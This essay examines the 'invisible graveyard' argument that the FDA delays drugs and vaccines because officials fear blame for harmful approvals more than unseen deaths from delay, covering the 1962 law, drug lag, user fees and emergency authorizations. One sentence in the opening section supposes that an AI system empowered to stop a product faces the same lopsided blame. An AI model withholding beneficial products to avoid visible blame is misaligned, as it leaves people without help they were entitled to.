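# Do regulators fear visible errors more than unseen deaths? The invisible graveyard argument in emergencies

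## What the invisible graveyard argument claims, and what its critics say instead

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines, vaccines and medical tests companies may sell. Proponents of the invisible graveyard argument, most of them economists, say that Congress and the press punish FDA officials for approving a harmful product but almost never for holding back a good one, so officials hold back too much for too long. The "invisible graveyard" refers to the people who die waiting and whose deaths nobody traces to the wait. The economist Milton Friedman was making this argument by 1973, and it reached a far larger audience during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans went without home tests that Europeans could already buy. Other observers blame the same delays on under-resourced agencies or bad leadership. The dispute also matters outside medicine, because any official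 with the power to stop a product, including an AI system, can face the same lopsided blame.

### What the FDA decides, and what changes in an emergency

The FDA has been a public health agency from its beginnings, and a core part of its work is ensuring that drugs are safe and effective, according to a law review article by Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024). Until 1962, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe, as the medical blog Science-Based Medicine points out. Now it has to show both, by testing the drug in people, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA reviewers then use the results to decide whether to approve the drug. The approval threshold is how probable it must be that a drug works before they approve it, and much of the dispute over the invisible graveyard argument is about whether that threshold is too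 high.

In a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can apply a lower standard of evidence. Since the early 2000s, it has been able to issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the use of an unapproved medical product once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. Full approval requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which normally means controlled trials. For an EUA, officials need only find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. They can withdraw the authorization later. A narrower route, compassionate use, gives particular patients a product that is still in trials.

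The phrase "may be effective" leaves so much to judgement that two officials could apply it to the same data and reach opposite decisions. This makes emergencies a good place to look for the influence of blame.

### How blame is supposed to produce delay

An official can make a wrong approval, which allows a product that turns out to be harmful or useless, or a wrongful delay, which refuses or holds back a product that would have done more good than harm. Many writers call these type I and type II errors, but they don't agree on which is which. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, uses type I for allowing a harmful drug, while *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, by the economist and columnist Walter Williams (2018), uses it for rejecting a good one. Statisticians define a type I error as the rejection of a true hypothesis,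 so either usage can be defended, depending on whether the starting hypothesis is "this drug does not work" or "this drug is safe and effective".

The argument starts from the claim that the public sees the harm from approving a bad drug more easily than the harm from withholding a good one. Klein and Tabarrok imagine a boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in his hospital bed, and the public blames the company, the officials who approved the drug and perhaps his doctor. If Tommy instead has a disease that an unapproved drug would cure, his parents probably never learn that the drug exists. FDA reviewers are immune from lawsuits for negligence, so the punishment they fear comes from congressional hearings, television exposés and newspaper columns, which all depend on having an identifiable victim.

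Milton Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980), his book with Rose Friedman, that anyone in a drug regulator's job, even with the best intentions, would put off many good drugs to avoid the remote chance of a newsworthy disaster. American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints the passage. He reasoned that an official who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in the babies of women who took it while pregnant, will see his name on every front page. An official who refuses a life-saving drug will hear complaints only from its manufacturer, whom the public will dismiss as greedy, and from a few disgruntled chemists and physicians. Rewards also favor caution. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide in the United States, received a gold medal from President Kennedy.

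Some first-hand testimony suggests that officials feel this pressure. Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count. "Whenever such a drug is disapproved, no inquiry will be made," he concluded. Sam Kazman, a lawyer, quotes him in *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from around 1990 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Schmidt was speaking before AIDS patients began protesting outside the agency, so his remark is good evidence for his own period but weaker evidence for later ones.

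The best-known inside account comes from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made with recombinant DNA. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is a single anecdote, and Miller published it nearly twenty years later, when he had become one of the agency's sharpest critics. But it shows the motive unusually clearly, because the supervisor had no doubts about the drug itself. Miller's standard example of the punishment such supervisors feared is the 1976 swine flu vaccine. In *Drug Kingpin*, a 2010 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, he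 calls a wrong approval a potential "career killer" for the individuals involved and a wrongful delay "usually a nonevent".

On this account, excessive caution slows decisions and also discourages the development of new drugs. Friedman argued that companies respond to an over-cautious agency by doing less research and by limiting it to the least controversial ideas, which are also the least innovative. Tabarrok, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), likewise counts among the victims people who die for want of drugs that no one developed because approval cost too much. Rejecting a good drug is also a longer-lasting error than approving a bad one. Doctors keep reporting what happens to patients on an approved drug, so a bad one eventually comes off the market, but no one collects this evidence on a drug that patients can't take.

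After Friedman proposed abolishing the FDA in 1973, readers wrote that they would rather keep it and have it behave better. He answered that this was like asking for a cat that barks. He argued that the agency's caution followed from the pressures on it as surely as a meow follows from the nature of a cat, and that replacing the people in charge would change very little.

The argument is older than the phrase "invisible graveyard". Admirers usually credit the phrase to Tabarrok or Williams, who both taught at George Mason University; the blog Mind and Market (2018), for example, credits Williams. But the passage from Williams's October 2010 column reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) mentions invisible victims, not a graveyard, and in 2018 Williams treated "invisible graveyard" as a term already in use. Tabarrok wrote in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation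 for Economic Education (FEE), that when the agency fails to approve a good drug "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". Six years before that essay, a commentary in The Washington Times (2009) quoted Bart Madden, a writer on drug policy who later wrote with Tabarrok, on "an invisible graveyard of enormous size". Madden may have taken the phrase from someone else, and Tabarrok or Williams may have used it before he did.

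### The argument in numbers

Suppose a drug prevents B = 1,000 deaths a month if it works and causes H = 250 deaths a month if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that it works. On average, releasing the drug causes (1 − p) × 250 deaths a month, and holding it back allows p × 1,000. An official who counts every death equally should release the drug when p exceeds H/(H + B), which here is 250/1,250, or 20%. A drug that will probably fail can still be worth releasing, because it prevents four times as many deaths if it works as it causes if it doesn't.

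Now suppose that the public blames the agency for every death from a wrong approval but for only a share v of the deaths from delay. An official who wants to minimise blame weighs (1 − p) × H against p × v × B, and releases the drug when

p > H/(H + vB).

With v = 1, the threshold is still 20%. With v = 0.1, meaning the agency is blamed for one in ten deaths from delay, the threshold is 250/350, or 71%, for the same drug and evidence. If p is 50%, waiting leads to 500 expected deaths a month and releasing the drug leads to 125, but the agency is blamed for only 50 of the deaths from waiting. The official therefore waits, and an expected 375 more people die each month than if the drug were released.

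Blame changes the decision only for drugs with a 20% to 71% chance of working, so it makes no difference at 10% or 90%. More trials usually move that chance up or down, so a good drug is typically approved late rather than refused permanently.

The share v can also change. Klein and Tabarrok concede that AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal, did put some pressure on officials for withholding drugs. Tabarrok told the Niskanen Center that during COVID-19 a lot of people "began to see the invisible graveyard" for the first time. If the public and politicians demand a cure strongly enough, v may even rise above 1. At v = 2 the threshold in the example falls to 11%, and an official will release a drug with a 15% chance of working, although it can be expected to kill about 210 people a month and save 150. The incentive explanation holds that agencies are slow because officials are blamed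 more for wrong approvals than for wrongful delays, so it also implies that agencies will be hasty when officials are blamed more for delays.

Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo did a related calculation for real diseases, which Tabarrok summarises in FEE's essay. They asked how large a risk of passing a useless treatment a clinical trial should tolerate, given how deadly the disease is and how much harm side effects do. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in advanced form, the best limit they found was 27.9%. This is the chance that a useless drug gets through, so it can't be compared directly with the 20% and 71% above. For prostate cancer the best limit was 1.2%, so the usual one is slightly too loose, which counts against the view that the FDA is too cautious about everything. The results also don't show whether officials fear blame or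 merely follow convention, because a single limit for every disease will be too strict for the deadliest ones in either case.

Critics can dispute the inputs. Brink Lindsey, who interviewed Tabarrok for the Niskanen Center, remarked that approving a drug that goes badly wrong could damage the agency's ability to regulate for years or decades. If so, the 250 deaths leave out most of the harm from a wrong approval. If H is raised to 1,000 to allow for lost trust, even an unbiased official who counts every death equally will want 50% certainty. Caution that looks like self-protection may therefore partly serve the public.

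The victims of wrong approvals are not always visible either. Morton Mintz, a journalist, replied to Friedman in *What the media left out in their obit on Milton Friedman* that thalidomide's victims lived in countries where drug regulation was absent, weak or had failed, and that cancers caused by dangerous substances may take 20 or 30 years to appear. Similarly, someone who dies of a disease while taking a useless drug for it looks like a victim of the disease. If the public traces only half of the deaths from wrong approvals, the blame-minimising threshold in the example drops from 71% to 56%, so the imbalance remains but is smaller than the story of Tommy suggests.

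The economist Casey Mulligan makes an opposing point. People who lack a vaccine turn to substitutes such as closing schools and cancelling medical appointments. Tabarrok, who discusses Mulligan's paper on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, says nobody tested them in randomised trials. The harm from these substitutes should count as part of the harm caused by delay.

### Too few resources, the wrong leaders or the wrong rules

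Evidence that the FDA is slow does not prove that fear of blame is the cause. The capacity explanation is that agencies lack staff, money, data systems, samples or factories. Tabarrok accepts this explanation for the years before 1992, when drug companies began paying the user fees that fund FDA reviewers. He told Lindsey that the agency "just didn't have the staff" in those years, and he blamed Congress for underfunding it. He also agreed that the worst early failures over COVID-19 testing happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which botched its own test and gave private laboratories no samples. Ramachandran (2025), a physician, made a broader argument of this kind in testimony to the US Senate, saying that new treatments depend on public institutions, above all the federal health agencies.

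Kazman denied that budgets or staff morale had anything to do with overcaution. A paper by Tabarrok, Joseph DiMasi and Christopher-Paul Milne offers better evidence against a pure resource explanation. They found wide differences in approval times between the FDA's own divisions, and Marginal Revolution reports that resources, the complexity of the work and differences in safety trade-offs did not easily account for them. The FDA replied that drug regulators elsewhere show similar differences between types of drug. Tabarrok then found that the European agency takes roughly the same time over all types, which Marginal Revolution presents as support for the view that some FDA divisions are simply more productive. The differences between divisions are also a problem for the incentive explanation, and management looks like part of the answer. All the divisions answer to the same Congress and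 the same newspapers, so the pressure of blame should slow them all alike unless, say, cancer patients make delay more visible than other patients do.

The leadership explanation is that agency heads and politicians cause delays or errors through their decisions, absence or interference. Miller's 2010 review includes examples, though he offers them as complaints about bias in the book he is reviewing. One FDA commissioner, Lester Crawford, overruled a decision to let pharmacies sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. Another, David Kessler, had officials search for reasons not to approve a hormone for dairy cows because, Miller says, Vice President Al Gore disapproved of it. In both cases, the decision was driven by a commissioner or politician who wanted a particular result, not by fear of a visible victim.

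Proponents of the incentive explanation disagree about how much leaders matter. Friedman's barking cats argument leaves them almost no room to change the FDA's decisions. Tabarrok, however, discussed the candidates for commissioner on Marginal Revolution after Donald Trump's 2016 election and wrote that the country needed one "who sees the invisible graveyard", which suggests he thought a commissioner could make a difference. Reason's *The COVID Reckoning Doesn't Go Far Enough*, published in April 2026, sides with Friedman: "The problem isn't who's in charge; it's that anybody is in charge at all." Yet the same article welcomes the shorter approval times promised by Marty Makary, a longtime critic of the agency whom Trump chose to lead it, and expresses concern that the next administration will undo his reforms. Both remarks assume that leaders change decisions, at least while they are in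 office.

*Reason* traces the problem to the effectiveness requirement that a 1962 law added. Kazman stresses a less noticed change in the same law. New drug applications had succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected them, but now they failed unless the FDA approved them, so an official who did nothing was in effect rejecting the drug. Someone who blames the written rules can expect delay even from FDA officials they consider brave, competent and well funded.

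These explanations lead to different expectations. If capacity was the problem and Congress doubles the number of reviewers, reviews should speed up but the threshold for approval should stay the same. Officials who would have taken a year to refuse a drug with a 50% chance of working would now refuse it in six months. If leadership was the problem, a new commissioner should make different decisions under the same law and with the same staff. If the rules were the problem, decisions should change when the rules do, including when an emergency declaration allows EUAs, whoever is in charge. If blame was the problem, the threshold should move with the publicity that deaths from delay receive, even when the law, staff and leaders stay the same.

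Few real events change only one of these things, and the causes affect each other. An agency short of reviewers or patient samples takes longer to learn whether a product works, so p stays below the official's threshold for longer, whatever the threshold is. Congress may underfund reviewers because voters can't see the deaths that faster reviews would prevent, so lopsided blame may itself cause the staff shortage. A commissioner willing to take the blame can lower the threshold while he holds the job, but his successor, facing the same committees and newspapers, can raise it again.

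## Drug approval in ordinary times, from the 1962 law to user fees

### How thalidomide carried a law about wasted money

The 1962 law that critics blame for much of the invisible graveyard began as an attempt to keep patients from wasting money. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug companies that sold minor variants of existing medicines at high prices and exaggerated what the drugs could do. He wanted companies to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe, but his bill was stuck in Congress when the thalidomide story broke.

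Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, on the ground that its manufacturer had not tested it properly. But that law also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay by the political scientist Seidman, reports that 1,200 American physicians received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets in this way. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 pregnant women, and ten of the babies had deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

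In July 1962 Morton Mintz, the journalist who later wrote the rebuttal to Friedman, told Kelsey's story in The Washington Post. According to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), which a former FDA employee reviews in the magazine Asterisk, staff of Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to Mintz to help the bill along. Kennedy gave Kelsey her medal in August, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Photographs of damaged babies, most of them in Europe, had moved Congress when three years of hearings about prices had not, as one would expect of politicians if the incentive explanation is right.

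The 1962 law only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster that led to it. It gave the FDA control over experiments on people, which would have prevented most of the American injuries. Its best-known provision required drugs to be effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, so that requirement would not have stopped it. The law also removed the time limit on FDA decisions. It called for well-controlled "investigations", and officials interpreted the plural to mean at least two successful trials. Seidman illustrates the burden with Parke-Davis's submissions, which ran to 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

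### What Peltzman measured

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) examined whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a formula that nobody has sold before, not a new brand or combination.

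To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman needed an estimate of what companies would have done without it. He assumed that they want a certain number of drugs on the market, N\*, which rises with the number of prescriptions people buy and the amount they spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between N\* and the number they already have, N, so the number of new drugs is

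n = k(N\* − N).

Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year (k = 0.67). The model explained 80% of the variation in those years. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

Peltzman concluded that the fall in new drugs had deprived patients of useful treatments while preventing little waste, because companies had been selling few useless drugs before the law. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have bought new drugs eagerly and then dropped them as they learned from experience. But demand for new drugs held up over the four years after their introduction, both before and after the law. Seidman gives Peltzman's estimates as about $100 million a year saved on ineffective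 drugs, against $300 million to $400 million lost because there were fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million lost to weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

Peltzman also checked his result against expert opinion, and these data are less favorable to him. Using the American Medical Association's published evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or as poor value beside an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, about half the share. He argued that waste had fallen, from $17.3 million to $3.4 million a year, but that the benefits from good drugs had fallen in about the same proportion.

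Peltzman also happened to find that hospitals, whose expert committees choose which drugs to stock, were at first far slower than ordinary doctors to buy the new drugs of 1960–62. The drugs took 5.6% of the hospital market in their categories and 14.0% of the outside market. Four years later the hospitals had nearly caught up. Peltzman suggested that a large institution might avoid risk because one wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he allowed that committees may simply be slow. If the first explanation is right, hospitals faced the same lopsided blame that economists describe at the FDA.

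The most damaging objection to Peltzman's projection is that introductions of new drugs might have declined without the law. They had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to the market, but Gieringer (1985), a policy analyst sympathetic to Peltzman's conclusions, notes in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that foreign countries saw a similar decline. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, because the public wanted safer drugs. Later evidence suggests that Peltzman was right that regulation reduced introductions but overstated the effect. Gieringer cites a study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and put the reduction due to regulation at 60%.

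Critics also doubted that a drug's sales measure its benefit to health. Worthless patent medicines sold well in the nineteenth century. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman that doctors often prescribed drugs they should hardly have used. FDA witnesses said that only important drugs mattered, and that their number had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change.

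Peltzman measured the effect of a law, even if he was right about everything. Carpenter makes this point in *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation (Ep. 121)* (2021), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. He says that the 1973 article was mostly about the regulation of research and that much of the slowness came from Congress. Even an unbiased FDA would have received fewer applications if it had to demand controlled trials. Peltzman's evidence therefore supports blaming the rules at least as well as it supports the incentive explanation.

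### The drug lag and the deaths attributed to it

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain, which had similar standards of medical practice and, he thought, similar regulation until 1962. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States for the decade to 1971. This gap, called the "drug lag", persisted. From 1977 to 1987, according to *The drug lag* (1989), Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs and the United States 41.

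A list like this does not show whether the drugs were any good, so Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and concluded that Americans should have had them. He also surveyed doctors and found that British doctors considered the drugs important, while most American doctors had never heard of them and so could not tell when a patient died for lack of one.

The most famous death estimate concerns practolol, a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart and reduces its workload. In *Rx*, a 1979 article, Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if it were available and heart attack patients used it "optimally". A British trial provided some evidence for this. Among 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks, those on practolol had significantly fewer deaths. But the researchers had to stop the trial early because practolol was causing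 serious damage to patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. According to *Testing times*, a study of British drug regulation, practolol became Britain's worst drug disaster of the 1970s. The study also found that British regulators had let new drugs onto the market knowing that their safety was uncertain, then demanded certainty before withdrawing them.

Wardell knew about the side effects and judged them small, controllable and acceptable to patients at such risk. He may have been right about the balance, but the figure of 10,000 rests on the assumptions that every patient who could benefit would have taken the drug and that it would have worked as well in ordinary practice as in the trial. It also leaves out propranolol, another beta-blocker, which American doctors could already prescribe. The British researchers thought their findings probably applied to other beta-blockers. Some patients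 with asthma or heart failure could take practolol but not propranolol, and their deaths belong in the estimate. For everyone else, the FDA's refusal of practolol mattered much less than whether doctors prescribed propranolol.

Wardell's estimate for nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, needs similar care. He calculated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA held the drug back. Econlib, an economics website, says the agency cleared it in 1971, five years after Britain, but in 1979 Wardell was still complaining of its "continued absence" as a treatment for epilepsy.

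Gieringer used a broader method, estimating how much new drugs had lowered death rates from eleven diseases or groups of diseases, among them high blood pressure, tuberculosis and pneumonia. He assumed that a delay postpones all the later benefits by the same length of time, so if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay means 1,000 more deaths. His "best guess" was that drugs had reduced deaths by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the estimates were. The assumption about delay is reasonable for a drug that doctors adopt at the same pace whenever it arrives, but it exaggerates the loss where patients have a decent substitute.

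Faster approval also caused visible harm. The FDA had set up a fast track for important drugs, and in 1982 the arthritis drug Oraflex passed through it and proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients. The company withdrew it, though some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

### The same law under different managers

Heart drugs are a better test of why the FDA was slow, because the agency's approach to them changed while the law did not. Between 1968 and 1972 it approved no new cardiovascular drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block these drugs distrusted whatever drug companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. Wardell describes another reviewing officer who in 1969 stopped Squibb from testing whether aspirin could prevent second heart attacks. Five years later the National Institutes of Health began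 paying for the same experiment.

FDA managers, who had once denied that a lag existed, began removing these bottlenecks in the early 1970s. In September 1974 Wardell told senators that the agency had "improved markedly". At the same hearings Richard Crout, director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, retracted an earlier claim that Americans had every important drug. The new managers worked under the same 1962 law and faced the same congressional committees as the old ones, so their success supports the leadership explanation and is evidence against Friedman's claim that replacing people would change very little.

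But Congress treated the improvement as a scandal. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the FDA of purging doctors who protected the public, and eleven FDA scientists testified that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug but never when they recommended one. An official inquiry in 1977 confirmed the purge and found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers hostile to drug companies. Top officials appointed by the Nixon administration had decided for themselves that approvals should be easier, and the inquiry did not find that the industry controlled the agency.

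Managers who hurried reviews had to defend themselves at hearings, while the slow reviewers before them had faced no such trouble over heart drugs. One FDA official, explaining how the agency coped with pressure, said responsibility for approvals was "too heavy for a government agency to bear alone" and that outside advisers were a way of broadening it. On this account, an advisory committee spreads the blame for a decision, though it can also improve it.

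### Carpenter's case for waiting

Carpenter explains delay without assuming that officials are biased. In an interview with the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, he defines a reputation as any set of beliefs that an audience holds about an organization. The FDA's audiences include Congress, doctors, scientists, patients and the drug industry, and its power depends on their trust. An approval that goes wrong damages that trust, and officials can't restore it by withdrawing the drug. In his interview with Cowen, Carpenter calls the resulting behavior "uncertainty avoidance", which he distinguishes from risk avoidance. Officials wait because they can learn more before making a decision that is hard to undo.

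Take again the imaginary drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a month if it works and causes 250 if it doesn't. At a 50% chance of working, an unbiased official who expects no further evidence should release it, because that saves an expected 375 lives a month. Now suppose that a trial will settle the question in one month. If officials release the drug at once and it turns out to be bad, they will need some time, say m months after the trial, to get it off the market. The expected cost of that is 125 lives for each of those months. Waiting for the trial is better when

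125m > 375,

which means whenever removing a bad drug would take more than three months. If removal takes a year, releasing the drug early saves 375 lives and costs 1,500.

The result reverses if the trial is slow. If it takes twelve months, early release saves an expected 4,500 lives in the meantime, and waiting is better only if a bad drug would stay on sale for more than three years after the trial ended. Carpenter's argument therefore supports waiting when evidence is coming soon and withdrawal is difficult, but not leaving a file in a queue, where nobody learns anything from the delay. Wardell, citing government auditors, put the average time from application to approval in 1979 at 34 months, against a statutory limit of six, and much of that time produced no new evidence.

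Uncertainty avoidance may also explain why larger and older companies tend to get quicker approvals, a pattern people often take as proof that companies control the FDA. Carpenter showed mathematically that this pattern can occur even if the regulator has no preference between companies.

He also argues that a strict agency produces evidence about which drugs work, a benefit that the drug lag figures leave out. Patients who recover can rarely tell whether a drug cured them, so a company could sell a useless drug for years on advertising alone. Because the FDA controls access to a profitable market, companies pay for the trials that produce this evidence. Cowen objected that surgeons develop new operations without FDA approval and still run plenty of trials. Tabarrok makes a similar point about drugs to the Niskanen Center. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe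 it for any other, and many leading treatments for cancer and heart disease are such "off-label" uses. But off-label drugs have already passed the FDA's safety tests and been shown to work for something, so they give only a limited idea of a world without the requirement.

Carpenter uses Exondys, a drug for the fatal muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, as an example of what happens when the FDA cuts corners. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, approved it over the objections of her staff and an advisory committee. Some insurers then refused to pay for it, saying they didn't know whether it worked. Insurers have their own reasons to reject an expensive drug, but the case suggests that approval helps patients less when informed buyers stop trusting it.

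The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Regulator Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that Carpenter's book avoids the most important question, whether American drug regulation is too strict or too weak. He argued that an agency can have a reputation for scientific rigour without being good at weighing harm against benefit. The criticism is fair if the theory is used to defend the FDA. If the agency's audiences notice only wrong approvals, an official who protects its reputation will behave much like Friedman's official who protects his job, and patients will die waiting for drugs in either case.

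### AIDS patients make delay visible

Carpenter's theory predicts that the FDA will speed up when one of its audiences starts to blame it for delay. Seidman notes an early case in which congressional interest may have helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The larger change came in the 1980s, when people with AIDS and cancer demanded access to drugs that were still in trials. AIDS patients were dying quickly, they were organised, and they could name the drugs they wanted. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP held a large protest at the FDA's headquarters. Protesters showed the public who was harmed by delay and who was to blame, as thalidomide's victims had done for wrong approvals.

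The FDA expanded compassionate use and began to approve some drugs based on fewer trials or on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as immune cell counts, that doctors expect to predict survival. Carpenter writes that attacks on the agency's "moral reputation" by cancer and AIDS patients were far more powerful than economists' complaints about the drug lag. In his view, the agency responded skilfully, in a way that preserved its power, rather than simply giving in.

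The episode fits the incentive explanation well, since the threshold fell for the patients whose deaths had become visible. Officials may instead have recognised that such a deadly disease justified more risk, and the FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, well before the protest at its headquarters. But many cancers had been killing nearly all their patients for decades without any such relaxation, so deadliness alone doesn't explain the timing.

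If protest changed the approval threshold, Friedman was too pessimistic about what an agency's critics could achieve. It would also mean that the patients who got faster approvals were those who could organise. People who would have benefited from a drug that no company had developed could not protest, because they didn't know who they were.

### User fees as a test

The user fees that began in 1992 are the closest thing to an experiment on the capacity explanation. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to review most applications within a set time, at first twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. The 1962 requirements stayed in place, but reviews became much faster, as the capacity explanation predicts. Tabarrok, who would normally distrust companies paying their regulator, says that the fees did "quite a bit of good" and that the FDA is now probably no worse than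 other countries' agencies.

In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared approvals from 2001 to 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 at Health Canada. Of the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States, as were 86% of the 154 approved in both the United States and Canada. Companies often apply first in the United States because it is the largest market, which partly explains these shares but does not affect the review times. The old drug lag had gone by this period, and the former FDA employee writing in Asterisk says that the agency has been the world's fastest reviewer of drugs in recent years and that its headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019.

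User fees could shorten only part of the wait. By Wardell's figures for 1976, almost nine years passed between the first request to test a successful drug in people and its approval, and clinical trials took six of those years. More reviewers do not make trials smaller, and the drugs that companies never develop don't appear in review times.

The user fees added reviewing capacity, but they also came with deadlines. A missed deadline was a visible failure that companies and Congress could count, so officials who had rarely faced consequences for slow reviews now did. The incentive explanation therefore also predicts faster reviews after 1992. Tabarrok can accept that the agency was understaffed without giving up his argument, and it is unclear from this change how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the deadlines.

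Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of faster reviews in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated the economic gains from selling drugs earlier and converted them into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. For the harm, they attributed to the fees the losses from drugs that companies submitted under the fee system and later withdrew for safety reasons. This gave at most about 56,000 life-years lost, which they called an extreme upper bound and which is less than half the lowest estimate of the gain. As in Peltzman's work, the weakness is that the life-years gained were calculated from what buyers paid, not from a count of patients who lived longer.

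In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that deadlines affected the timing of officials' decisions, with approvals bunching in the last weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

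FDA staff challenged the accuracy of the data. The Asterisk reviewer, who joined the agency the year the paper appeared, says colleagues were busy preparing the reply and naturally disagreed with the paper. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The finding is plausible, because a reviewer with unanswered questions and a few days left must either approve the drug or miss the target. It would also mean that fees lowered the threshold for some drugs, which would not follow from the capacity explanation.

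Suspicion of the fees added to the agency's troubles. In 2004 the public learned that the painkiller Vioxx was causing heart attacks and strokes, and that the FDA had been slow to act on the evidence. The share of Americans who rated the agency's work on drug safety and effectiveness good or excellent fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Carpenter would keep the money but call it a tax and no longer tie it to performance targets. The agency would retain its extra capacity without the pressure of deadlines, but some of the delay would probably return.

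Generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, offer another test. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan found that more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped after Congress renewed the fee programme for generics in 2017 and barriers to making them fell. He estimates that easier entry discourages companies from inventing new drugs, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose.

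### One standard for every disease

Faster reviews leave open how much evidence the FDA should require. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied the method described in the previous section to 25 of the deadliest diseases. They estimated the harm of rejecting a useful drug from the death and disability the disease causes in the United States, and they chose the trial size and the standard of proof together. A larger trial reduces both kinds of error but makes patients wait longer for the result.

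The usual 2.5% limit again came out much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Officials who wanted only to avoid blame for wrong approvals would have no reason to be too lax about prostate cancer, so the pattern looks more like the result of a scientific convention than of officials' fear.

The FDA already departs from that convention. The Asterisk reviewer reports that the agency has become more willing to accept small trials, and trials without a placebo group, for rare diseases and targeted cancer drugs, partly because of patient advocates. So the real standard for a deadly cancer is looser than 2.5% suggests, though nobody has set it by openly weighing the harms of each kind of error, as Isakov and her colleagues propose. Diseases with effective advocates may get this flexibility before others that are just as deadly.

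### Fewer staff and impatient leaders in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration changed both the FDA's staff and its leadership. The agency lost an estimated 15% of its employees, according to Asterisk, and many experienced managers left. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary that year, openly distrusted the agency, and its political leaders overruled staff decisions. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". Even drug companies, which might have been expected to welcome a weaker regulator, were worried.

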